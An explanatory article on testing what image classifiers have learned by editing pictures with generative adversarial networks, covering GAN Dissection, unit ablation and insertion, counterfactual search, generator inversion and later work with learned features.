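# Testing what a vision model has learned by editing images with generative adversarial networks

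## How editing an image can test a vision model

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. It learns from labeled examples, so the people who train it do not choose which features of a picture it will use, and often do not know which ones it uses. A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces pictures. Researchers have used GANs to change one object or property in a picture at a time to find out which features a given classifier responds to.

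Suppose a classifier that sorts photographs by kind of place scores a photograph of a city park at 0.85 for the label "park". Someone then removes the trees with an editing program, leaving the lawn, path, benches and light unchanged, and the classifier scores the new picture at 0.40. If the pictures differ only in the trees, the trees account for the drop. If the new score were 0.84 instead, the trees would have made almost no difference in this photograph, though they might in another. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) applies the same procedure to real models. It removes objects from 80 categories, fills the holes with a second network and compares the model's output before and after.

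The test works only if the edit changes nothing but the trees. Much of the technical work goes into meeting this condition or finding out how badly a given edit violates it.

### Why correlations and heatmaps fall short

A cheaper check would be to gather a few thousand photographs, note which ones contain trees, and compare the scores. The ones with trees will very likely score higher for "park". But places with trees also tend to have lawns, and a classifier that responded only to lawns would give the same result. This is confounding: two concepts occur together in the data, so their effects mix. (A concept, here, is any property of an image that people can name, such as "tree", "door" or "eyeglasses".)

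Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, built a simple test case with a known answer. Each image held one bar, and a network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Colour was irrelevant to the task, but in one version of the dataset 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network still ignored colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its prediction. But TCAV, an established method for scoring how much a concept matters to a classifier, gave colour a score of 1.0, compared with zero on a balanced version of the dataset. TCAV's score reflected the correlation in the data rather than the network's use of colour.

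Correlations between attributes can suggest a dependence that does not exist or fail to reveal one that does. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) studied classifiers for 40 facial attributes by altering faces until the score for one attribute fell, then measuring the scores for the others. "Male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated in the training labels and the classifiers' outputs, yet altering a face to lower one score barely changed the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are only weakly correlated in the labels and outputs, but their scores changed together when faces were altered.

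Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, have a different limitation. A heatmap colours each part of a picture by how strongly the classifier's score depends on it. This is useful and takes little computation, but it doesn't show which property of the part matters. Suppose the map for the park photograph is bright over the trees. The классifier's score might depend on their green colour, leafy texture, height, the darkness underneath, or the fact that they are trees. Similarly, maps for "big nose" and "pointy nose" could both light up only the nose. *Explaining in Style* (2021) notes that heatmaps handle size and colour poorly, and that they can mark an area where a change would affect the result without showing what change to make. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) distinguish between "where" and "what" in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*.

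*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, found that saliency maps helped people notice the features they highlighted but usually left out general attributes of a picture, which belong to no particular pixels. The study warns that a map may lead people to discount whatever it does not highlight. Editing an image can, at least in principle, test these general attributes too. For example, an experimenter can turn a tree's leaves brown, or remove the tree and keep the picture's overall greenness.

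### How a GAN works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the idea. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator, D, takes in an image and returns the probability that it came from the training photographs and not from the generator. Training alternates between them:

1. Draw a batch of random lists and let the generator turn them into images. Take a batch of real photographs as well. Adjust the discriminator so that its probability rises on the real photographs and falls on the generated images.
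2. Draw new random lists. Adjust the generator so that the discriminator's probability rises on the images it now produces.
3. Repeat, many thousands of times.

Goodfellow's team compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each side improving because the other does. In symbols, both networks act on one quantity,

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real photograph and E stands for an average. The discriminator's training pushes V up and the generator's pushes it down. With networks of unlimited capacity the contest has a single end point, at which generated images follow the same distribution as the photographs and the discriminator returns ½ for everything. Real networks carry no such guarantee. One known failure is that the generator maps many different random lists to the same image, so that its output has far less variety than the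 data.

The generator is trained without labels or lists of objects. *Image Generation Models* (2026) notes that it gets only the signal that comes back through the discriminator, which has no further use once training ends.

The list of random numbers is called the latent vector. In the GAN that Bau and colleagues analysed in 2020, it has 512 entries, and the generator turns it into an image of 256 by 256 pixels in 15 steps, called layers. Each layer takes in a stack of small maps and outputs another stack. A unit is one channel of a layer, meaning one map in the stack. The fourth layer has 512 units, each a coarse grid of 8 by 8 values. Later layers work on finer grids, and the last one outputs the colours of the pixels.

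This structure lets an experimenter edit an image in two ways. Changing the latent vector can alter the whole scene, while changing a few units at a few positions on the grid can alter one part of it. Some units control the drawing of trees or doors. Classifiers also have layers and units, but a classifier's lampshade unit responds to a lampshade already in the picture, whereas a generator's lampshade unit is active before the picture exists and helps produce the lampshade.

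### What goes where the tree stood

Removing an object from a picture leaves a hole that has to be filled. Older methods filled it with grey, a blur or random colour. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) argues that these fills produce pictures unlike any the classifier was trained on. If the score for "park" drops when a grey tree-shaped patch replaces the tree, it may have dropped because the tree is gone or because the patch was added, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone.

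Chang's team instead let a generative model fill the hole with content that suits the surroundings. They compared six fills, including a GAN trained to complete images, on 1,971 pictures from the ImageNet collection. For each fill, they mapped the pixels the classifier needed and measured how much of that region fell outside a box drawn around the object. The maps made with the GAN's fills had the least area outside the box. This result favours the GAN, but the measure counts everything outside the box as an error, even when the classifier really does use the background and the map should include it. Chang's team call the measure a proxy, and it is a better one for object classifiers than for scene classifiers.

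An image-completion GAN can do this because its discriminator penalises fills that do not match. The result is more surprising for a generator that draws whole scenes from a latent vector. When Bau and colleagues switched off the tree units in a generator of church scenes, walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The generator had learned from 1.26 million photographs of churches, in which walls continue behind trees, but nothing in the training procedure I have described rewards it for producing a sensible picture when some units are forced to zero. The researchers concluded that the generator computes more of the building than the finished picture shows.

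When a generator removes a tree from an image, it has to invent the wall behind it, because it has no access to what actually stood there. An invented wall is good enough for testing a classifier, since the test only requires a picture that could have been a photograph, with the tree gone and the rest in place.

### Two questions about two networks

The literature often conflates what a generator has learned about scenes with what a separate classifier has learned. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studies the generator. It aims to explain how a network produces an image, a subject that earlier work on explaining classifiers had mostly not addressed. If a generator will draw a door on a building but not in the sky, that is evidence about the generator and its training photographs, but it does not show whether another network uses doors to recognise a church.

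The 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues addresses both questions, with separate experiments. Their classifier sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. To learn how it recognised ski resorts, they switched off units inside it, without using a GAN. Four of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four cut the classifier's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%.

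An experimenter who edits the photograph needs only the classifier's score, not access to its internal units. But the test depends on what the generator has learned to draw. *Explaining in Style* gives the example of a GAN trained on images of the retina, which will not necessarily draw the signs of a particular disease. If it does not, no edit made with it can show that a classifier depends on those signs, and a null result reflects a limit of the GAN. Neither network establishes what is true of the world; for example, a classifier may depend heavily on trees to recognize parks, even though plenty of real parks have none.

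### Concept edits, searched counterfactuals and adversarial examples

In a concept edit, the experimenter picks one concept in advance, changes it in a picture, and sees how the classifier's output changes. Removing the trees from a picture of a park is one example. The average change in score over many pictures measures how much the classifier depends on that concept. The method cannot find a feature that nobody thought to test.

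A searched counterfactual starts from the decision. A program looks for a small, realistic change that alters the classifier's answer, and people then inspect the result and try to name what changed. The outcome might be a statement such as "with larger pupils, this cat would have scored 10% lower for 'cat'", to borrow the illustration in *Explaining in Style*. Cohen and colleagues run the search as follows. An encoder turns a face into a latent vector z₀. The program works out in which direction a small change of that vector would raise the classifier's score f most steeply, and steps the opposite way:

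z = z₀ − λ · ∂f/∂z

A decoder turns the new vector back into a face. The program adjusts the step size λ until the score has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise again. The edited face can reveal an unsuspected dependence, but several features may change together, and the picture alone does not show which changed the score.

An adversarial example also changes the classifier's answer, but people cannot see or cannot interpret the alteration. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make a network mislabel an image. In the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, an attack made the classifier label a photograph of a ski resort "bedroom", though the photograph looked the same to a person. The network's units for snow and mountains weakened, and its units for beds and sofas became active where the photograph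 showed neither. Such an attack shows that the classifier is fragile, but not whether it uses beds to recognise bedrooms in ordinary photographs or which visible change would have altered its answer.

The distinction between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples is less clear than these descriptions suggest, because the same formula can produce both by finding the image closest to the original that receives a different label. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that the two are formally equivalent and differ in what the change means to people. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees, arguing that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn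 until it really is a 9, but no adversarial examples.

Freiesleben's argument shows that the two concepts differ, but it is less useful for sorting edited photographs. Suppose an edit removes the trees from a park, and the classifier changes its label to "car park" even though the picture still shows a park. The new label is wrong, but the picture is still a good test because anyone can see what changed. Browne and Swift's emphasis on meaning therefore seems the more useful guide for sorting such pictures. A generator helps by limiting the search to plausible pictures, whereas an attack on raw pixels has no such limit.

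Researchers now do much of this editing with diffusion models, which form an image by removing noise in steps, and flow models, which learn a path from noise to image. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion as a major direction for visual counterfactuals, *CLEAR* (2026) uses a flow model, and *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) lets users switch named concepts on and off. The GAN experiments still set out the method, since researchers using the newer models must also change one thing, hold the rest fixed and read the score again. It is also unusually easy to see what the experimenter did in a GAN, because it has a single latent vector and units that a researcher can switch by hand.

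## GAN Dissection: the units that draw trees and doors

To remove a tree by switching off units, one must first know which of the hundreds of units in a layer draw trees. *GAN Dissection*, the 2018 paper by Bau and colleagues, finds them in two stages. The team first compared each unit's map with the finished picture to identify units that were active where, say, trees appeared. They then forced those units off and on and measured how the amount of tree changed. The second stage was needed because the first could not show whether the units produced the trees or were merely active in the same places.

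The generators were Progressive GANs, which are trained on small images first and then on larger ones. Each was trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. A layer's output must contain the information about every tree in the picture, because the later layers receive no other input. Bau's team wanted to know whether that information is in a few units that could be changed separately or mixed across all of them.

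### Matching a unit's map to an object

For one unit and one kind of object, the comparison runs as follows:

1. Generate an image and keep the unit's map.
2. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and mark every pixel where its value exceeds a threshold.
3. Run a segmentation network on the image. This separate network labels each pixel with what it shows, which gives a second set of pixels, the ones labelled "tree".
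4. Repeat this for a sample of images (1,000 in the paper's examples) and measure how far the two sets of pixels coincide.

The measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = E|M ∧ S| / E|M ∨ S|

Here M is the set of pixels that the unit marks, S is the set that the segmenter labels as the object, and E is an average over images. The top line counts pixels in both sets and the bottom line counts pixels in at least one, so the IoU is 1 when the sets match exactly. Suppose the segmenter labels 20 pixels of an image "tree", the unit marks 16, and 12 pixels are in both sets. The union then has 20 + 16 − 12 = 24 pixels, and the IoU is 12/24, or 0.5.

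The score depends heavily on the threshold. In 2018 the team chose a threshold for each pairing of unit and object, the one that made the unit's mask most informative about the segmenter's, measured as the two masks' mutual information divided by their joint entropy on a separate set of images. In 2020 Bau and colleagues used a simpler rule and marked the top 1% of every unit's values. This caps the score for large objects. If trees fill 20% of all pixels and a unit can mark only 1%, its IoU cannot exceed 0.01/0.20, or 0.05, even if every marked pixel lies on a tree. Such scores can still rank units for one object, but they are poor for comparing a tree unit with a door unit.

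Under the 2018 rule, one unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a living-room generator matched sofas with 0.29. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit was not tied to one pattern of pixels. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a match if its IoU was above 0.05 and the two masks agreed on more than 75% of pixels. Neither threshold is high. If trees fill 10 pixels out of 100 and a unit marks 11, one shared pixel gives an IoU of 1/20, or 0.05. The masks then agree on 81 pixels, 80 of which are blank in both. A label near the cut-off is therefore weak evidence until someone tests the unit by switching it off.

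Every measurement in this line of work depends on the segmenter, which also makes mistakes. Bau and colleagues report that its mean IoU is only 23.4% on objects, compared with 54.2% on materials. The object mean covers hundreds of classes, many of them rare, and segmenters usually do better on large, common things such as trees and buildings. Generated images are a further problem because the segmenter was trained on real photographs. When the team dissected an older GAN that drew distorted bedrooms, the segmenter labeled parts of the rooms "sky", "ground" and "building". These labels disappeared once the team left out the units that were most active in unrealistic pictures.

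The 2018 paper checks the automatic labels against human judgments. Between five and nine workers described each of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator, after looking at the image patches where the unit was most active. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of these units, and the label matched the workers' word in 104 cases. Most of the other labels were near misses, such as "curtain" for "window". A second group of workers rated the 154 automatic labels and accepted 149.

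The disagreements have two main causes. Some units match things the segmenter has no label for, such as the white bands at the top and bottom of a letterboxed picture. In other cases, the workers had seen too few images. They labeled one unit "sofa" from its top 20 images, while the algorithm labeled it "ceiling" from 1,000. Each label was correct for the images it was based on, so it is risky to name a unit from only its top few images.

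### Where the object units are

Units match objects best in the middle layers of the network. In a living-room generator with 14 internal layers, Bau and colleagues found only two units in the first layer that tended to match an object, both times the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or their parts. From layer 10 onwards, units matched materials, edges and colours. A kitchen generator in the 2020 paper showed the same pattern. The match was best in its fifth layer, which had 19 units for whole objects, 41 for parts of objects, six for colours and one for a material.

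This is why the experiments edit the middle layers. An edit to the first layer would change much of the scene at once, and an edit near the end could recolour a tree but hardly remove it. After an edit to the fourth layer, about ten more layers still compute edges, texture and lighting.

What the units match also depends on the training photographs. Kitchen generators have units for stoves, and a conference-room generator has separate units for people's heads and bodies. Better generators have units for a wider variety of things. When the discriminator of a Progressive GAN received statistics about whole batches of images, the pictures became more realistic, and the number of different objects, parts and materials with a matching unit rose by more than 40%.

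### Forcing units off and on

To test whether units cause an object to appear, the experimenter stops the generator at the chosen layer, changes some values and lets the remaining layers finish the picture. Write r for the layer's output and f for all the layers after it, so that the image is f(r). Bau and colleagues choose a set of units and a set of positions on the grid. Ablation sets those units to zero at those positions, and insertion sets them to a constant k. Everything else in r keeps its value. If x_a is the image after ablation and x_i the image after insertion, the average causal effect on an object c is

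δ = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)],

where s_c is 1 for a pixel that the segmenter labels c and 0 for any other. The average runs over random images and positions. Suppose trees cover 30% of the pixels with the units on and 8% with the units off. The difference is 0.22. The team then divide by the object's usual share of the picture, so that rare objects and common ones are comparable. If trees normally cover 20%, the result is 1.1.

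The constant k holds one value per unit, and these values differ between objects. For doors, a unit's value is its average activation at positions where generated images show a door, weighted by how much of each position the door covers. Setting all 512 units to their door values at one position tends to produce a door there. Finding the few units that account for the effect is harder, since there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512.

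Instead of trying combinations, the team gave each unit a weight α between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to intervene on it. Partial ablation turns a value r into (1 − α)r, and partial insertion turns it into αk + (1 − α)r. The search then takes four steps:

1. Start with weights in proportion to each unit's IoU with the object, so that the best match has weight 1.
2. Sample images and positions. Half of the positions show the object. The other half do not, but would if all units were set to k.
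3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make −δ + λ‖α‖ as small as possible. The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second penalises large weights, which keeps the set of units small.
4. Keep the 20 largest weights and set the rest to zero.

A large δ does not prove that the generator needs these units to draw the object, because the formula compares the image with the units on to the image with them off and leaves out the unedited image. A set of 20 units could have a large δ because it produces trees wherever it is switched on, even if other units still draw the ordinary trees when those 20 are off. For an experimenter who wants to remove trees, the relevant measure is the effect of ablation alone.

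### Removing trees, people and windows

Bau and colleagues measured this effect in 2020 on the church generator. They skipped the optimisation, ranked the units of the fourth layer by their IoU with trees and switched off the top 20. Over 10,000 random images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Other objects changed little, and walls and windows filled the gaps left by the trees.

Almost half of the tree pixels survived, so other units must also contribute to trees. Switching off more units removes more trees, as the 2018 paper shows, but the procedure never gives full control over whether trees appear. If half a tree remains in the edited image, a classifier's score may change little because the edit was incomplete, even if the classifier relies on trees.

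Windows give more direct evidence that several units can draw the same kind of object. Unit 314 in the kitchen generator matches parts of windows. Bau and colleagues took 800 generated kitchens with a large window and 800 without, and tried to distinguish them using only this unit's peak activation. A threshold on that activation was right 78.2% of the time. But many kitchens had large windows even though the unit was inactive, so switching it off could not have changed those pictures.

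How well removal works also depends on the object and the scene. In a conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues switched off a different set of 20 units for each kind of object. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms, as hard as tables and chairs were to remove from conference rooms. In some scenes the generator replaced a window with a similar-looking object such as a painting.

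The team suggest that some objects are hard to remove because the training photographs almost always include them. Conference rooms practically always have chairs, so the generator never had to learn to draw one without them, whereas people are only sometimes present. This is plausible, and it fits the bedrooms, which nearly always have a window. But the team did not test it against a simpler explanation, that 20 units may be too few for some objects. The living-room generator has 65 units in one layer that match sofas, and the dining-room generator has 31 that match tables or parts of tables. Switching off 20 of these would leave 45 active in the first generator and 11 in the second.

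### Adding doors

To insert a door, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in the fourth layer of the church generator to their door values at a single position of the 8 by 8 grid. When the position was on a building, a door appeared whose size, angle, material and style suited the wall around it. The intervention was always the same, so the differences between the doors must have come from the rest of the picture. If the position was close to an existing door, that door sometimes grew larger.

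The same intervention produced no door in the sky or on a tree. The 2020 study repeated the test at every grid position in 10,000 images, forcing each unit to the level it exceeds only 1% of the time. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and almost never in trees or sky. The generator therefore cannot be used to test how a classifier responds to a door in the sky, which limits what such tests can cover.

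To find out where the door gets lost, the team measured how far the activations in each later layer moved, relative to their usual size. A small change in the fourth layer grew through the network and peaked at layer 12, and its effect on the last layers was stronger near buildings than near trees or sky. So the later layers amplify the change in some surroundings and damp it in others, but the paper does not explain how. It is also unclear whether the generator has learned a rule about where doors belong. The later layers had never processed door activations in the middle of a sky during training, and they may respond weakly only because the input is unfamiliar.

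### Units that produce artefacts

Generators sometimes draw badly distorted pictures, and researchers can use the same method to look for the units responsible. For each of the 512 units in one layer, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, in which the unit was most active, and flagged the unit if those images showed obvious artefacts. They found 20 such units in about ten minutes. They then measured the quality of the pictures before and after switching off those 20.

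The measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception turns every picture into a list of numbers that describes its content. For each set, one computes the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. The distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

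where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and two sets with the same averages and the same covariances score zero. FID describes whole collections of images, so it cannot tell whether a particular picture has a fault.

Switching off the 20 artefact units lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the gain came from the choice of units. People also preferred the repaired picture to the original in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% for pictures with random units off. However, the test used 10,000 generated images in which the artefact units were highly active, so these figures show how much the repair helps faulty pictures. The gain over the generator's ordinary output would presumably be smaller.

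The team also tried to find such units without human judgement. They generated 200,000 images and, for each unit, computed the FID of the 10,000 that activated it most. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were also on the list that people had made.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, tested this automatic version on three generators. They sorted generated images by hand, kept 1,000 faulty ones for each generator, and measured FID again after switching units off. They also proposed another way to choose units, in which they trained a classifier to recognise faulty images, used a heatmap to locate the fault, and picked the units whose maps overlapped most with the faulty area.

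| Units switched off | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units that overlap with the fault | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |

Removing units chosen by FID helped with churches and bedrooms but left faces worse than random removal did. The unit with the fifth-worst score in the church generator was active in pictures that looked natural. Random removal also did harm in these experiments, though it had not in 2018. Tousi and colleagues report removing 20% of a layer's units, about 100 out of 512, which may account for the difference.

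One fault, a broken texture on church walls, shows why a fixed list of 20 units can fail. The fault involved many units, and neither automatic list contained all of them. It disappeared when the researchers picked 15 units by hand for that fault alone. Removing more and more units also shrank a stain in the corner of one picture, but it degraded the trees and the church too. A gentler method, which weakened units step by step over several layers, gave the best FID on all three generators. However, it sometimes caused leakage, an unintended change to another concept, by removing the glasses from people's faces.

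### GANPaint

Bau and colleagues used the unit sets to build an online drawing program called GANPaint. The user starts from a generated picture of a building and picks a button such as "tree", "door" or "dome". Each button controls 20 units. The program sets those units to a high value where the user paints and to zero where the user erases. The remaining layers then produce the new picture. In one example from the 2020 paper, a user painted a dome over a church's steeple, and the new picture had a dome there that fitted the rest of the building.

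The program shares the strengths and weaknesses of the experiments behind it. Trying to paint a door in the sky will not produce one. The brush is also coarse, because one position in the fourth layer, where the units for trees and domes lie, corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square in an image 256 pixels wide. The program also needs the activations from which the generator produced the image. Photographs have no such activations, so editing them requires a further step.

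### Whether single units are the right thing to study

The successful edits switched 20 units at a time, and the optimisation represents a concept as a list of 512 weights. Later researchers have argued about whether units are good building blocks even when combined this way, or whether it is better to look for groups of units or directions that involve many units.

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) objected early on, in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, that the activities of many units are closely tied together, so changing a concept independently may require changing a group of units. They also warned that forcing a unit to a set value can push later layers into a range they never learned to handle. Instead, they generated two images and copied a unit's values from the second into the first, so that each unit at least took values that occur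 naturally. They recorded which pixels changed for each unit, then grouped the units that affected similar parts of the image. In simple face generators, this consistently gave three groups, for the background, the face and the hair. Swapping the whole hair group transplanted one person's hair onto another without visible seams.

This procedure needs no segmenter, and borrowed values work better than zeros. But three groups are too coarse for most tests. An experimenter who wants to add eyeglasses or remove one tree cannot choose that concept in advance and has to use the groups the procedure finds.

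The evidence that single units control single attributes is stronger in StyleGAN, a later GAN design, than in the church generator, though it varies with the attribute. StyleGAN converts the latent vector into a set of style values, each of which adjusts one channel across the whole picture. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) found that a single channel often appeared to control a single attribute. For each image region, between four and ten of the ten most localised channels controlled something the researchers considered meaningful. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) found that one channel was enough to control lipstick, but proposed edits with several channels for other attributes.

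Since then, much of the field has turned from units to learned features. The reason, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for finding features. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations h as a sum of a few vectors from a long list:

h ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ, with most of the s equal to zero.

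Each vector f is a feature, and adding it to h changes many units at once in fixed proportions.

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) compared raw channels with learned features in the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5. They searched for the picture that most strongly activates a given channel or feature. One raw channel gave a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Two learned features gave clear results, one a human figure and the other strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The images that activated the second feature shared this diagonal arrangement but no object, so a segmenter with a list of objects could not have labelled the feature. The researchers based the comparison on their own visual judgement of a handful of examples.

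*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) used a more systematic test on FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter model. A language model described each feature from the images that activated it most, then judged whether other images fitted the description. Learned features scored higher than single neurons overall, although a few neurons scored extremely well. When the team added features to change a picture, the context limited the effect, much as it had with the doors. A feature for anime style worked with the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect with "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details.

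Single units may still be worth studying. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a study of language models, found that many learned features correspond closely to individual neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features when judged by the examples that activated them most, but harder when the sample also included weaker activations. This resembles the case of the unit that people labelled "sofa" and the algorithm labelled "ceiling". Learned features also have problems. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), some concepts form curved surfaces in the space of activations, and a sparse autoencoder breaks such a surface into many overlapping pieces, so no single feature represents the concept. Features also come without names, so someone still has to find the one for "tree". *CASL* (2026) addresses this by aligning features with labelled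 concepts.

The closest comparison for editing is *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), which David Bau co-authored. The researchers generated pairs of pictures with SDXL Turbo, a fast diffusion model. Each pair used the same random noise, but the prompts differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". A segmenter located the relevant area in each picture. The researchers then moved the most distinctive features, or the most distinctive neurons, from one picture's computation to the other's, and measured how well the result matched the new prompt and how much it differed from the original picture. They also tried moving the whole difference in activations, without selecting features or neurons.

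Learned features did best in eight of the nine kinds of edit, including changes of colour, material and background. The exception was deleting an object, which is the edit an experimenter needs to test whether a classifier depends on trees. When deletion failed, the object often turned up elsewhere in the picture. Moving the whole difference was also highly effective across the edits. Each kind of edit had only 20 to 47 examples, and the neurons came from an architecture very different from a Progressive GAN, so the result does not show that features would have beaten the tree units in the church generator.

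## Changing a chosen concept in a real photograph

Classifiers are used on photographs, so an experimenter will want to test them on photographs too. A photograph has no generator activations to edit, so the experimenter must first find a latent vector, or a set of internal activations, from which the generator can recreate it. Researchers call this search inversion and the recreated image the reconstruction. The experimenter can then edit the reconstruction like any other generated image.

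### Two ways to invert a generator

One way is to optimise the latent vector. The program starts from some z, draws G(z), measures how far the result is from the photograph x, and adjusts z by gradient descent to reduce the difference. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, measure the difference as

L = ‖x − G(z)‖₁ + 10 · Σᵢ (1/Mᵢ) ‖Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(G(z))‖₁.

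The first term adds up the differences in colour between the two pictures, pixel by pixel. The second compares their activations in several layers of VGG, an image classifier, where Fᵢ is a layer and Mᵢ its number of features. Colour alone is a poor measure of how similar two pictures look, because two pictures of the same brick wall, one shifted by a few pixels, look alike but differ at almost every pixel.

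The other way is to train an encoder, a second network that takes a picture and returns a latent vector. Researchers can train it on generated images because they know which vector produced each one. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) notes that optimisation usually needs thousands of updates for every photograph, while an encoder needs one pass. Many methods combine the two by starting optimisation from the encoder's estimate.

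The starting point matters because the search easily gets stuck at a vector that no small change improves. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, tried several methods on 100 images produced by a 15-layer generator of church images, so an exact solution existed for each one. Optimising z from scratch recovered neither the vector nor the picture. An encoder trained in the ordinary way did slightly better, and starting the optimisation from its output helped only a little more.

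The team then made the problem easier by searching for the output of the fourth layer, which has 8 × 8 × 512 = 32,768 values, instead of the latent vector, which has 512. They trained a small inverse network for each layer, chained these networks into an encoder, and used the search to make small corrections to the encoder's estimate. On generated images, this recovered the activations and the pixels with a correlation above 99%. The fourth layer also contains the units for trees and doors, so an experimenter can edit the recovered activations directly.

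Photographs are much harder to reconstruct than generated images. The reconstruction roughly keeps the colours and shapes of a scene but loses detail. Because the same search succeeds on generated images, the more likely cause is that the generator cannot produce every photograph.

### Adapting the generator to one photograph

In the photo-editing paper, Bau and colleagues restore the lost detail by adjusting the generator to each photograph. The early layers stay fixed, and the later ones, which draw the fine detail, change in four steps:

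1. Invert the photograph to get its fourth-layer activations.
2. Edit the activations where the user has marked the picture, for instance by setting the dome units to zero there.
3. Multiply the output of each later layer except the last by 1 + δᵢ, where a small extra network supplies the corrections δᵢ.
4. Train the extra network for 1,000 steps, so that the new picture matches the photograph outside the marked region.

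The training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖(G′(z_e) − x) ⊙ (1 − mask)‖₁ + 0.1 · Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖²

Here G′ is the adjusted generator, z_e is the edited activations, and the mask is 1 inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere. The first term therefore excludes the region to be changed. The second term keeps the corrections small, so that the edit still has its usual effect. Changing the weights of the later layers directly worked less well, because the generator became too sensitive to small changes in the activations and produced artefacts.

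The procedure takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics processor. The team measured how accurately it reproduced a photograph without an edit, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which a 10-point increase means one-tenth the squared error. The PSNR averaged 24.6 after 100 steps and 30.6 after 1,000, so the longer run had about a quarter of the squared error of the shorter one.

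The team also asked 206 workers which of two edited pictures looked more realistic, with 1,200 comparisons for each rival method. Only 37.4% of the choices favoured the unadapted generator. Laplacian pyramid blending, an older way to merge two pictures, got 47.2%, which is close to a tie. All the comparisons used the same 20 edited images. For a classifier test, the rest of the picture must stay as it was, and PSNR is more relevant to that than the workers' judgments of realism.

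Adaptation does not repair a bad edit or teach the generator new objects. When a user tried to remove all the chairs from a room, distorted pieces resembling chair legs remained. Cars and lampposts in front of a church can remain outside the marked region because the adjusted layers reproduce them from the photograph, but the program cannot add a car if the generator is unable to draw one. The generator draws everything inside the marked region itself, so a person standing in front of a door would probably disappear along with the door.

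### What generators leave out

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* examines which objects GANs leave out of their images. Bau and colleagues ran a segmentation network with 336 object classes on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 photographs of the same kind of scene, then compared how many pixels each class covered. They summarised the differences with the FID formula, replacing the Inception network's features with pixel counts per class. For bedrooms, this distance was 428.4 for the older WGAN-GP, 85.2 for a Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. The distance between two samples of real bedroom photographs was 5.57, so even StyleGAN's gap is more than sampling noise.

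In the pictures from the Progressive GANs, the shortages were these:

| Generator | Classes with too few pixels |
|---|---|
| Churches | people, cars, fences |
| Bedrooms | people, cushions, carpets, lamps, several types of furniture |
| Kitchens | chairs, stove exhausts |
| Living rooms | coffee tables, ottomans |

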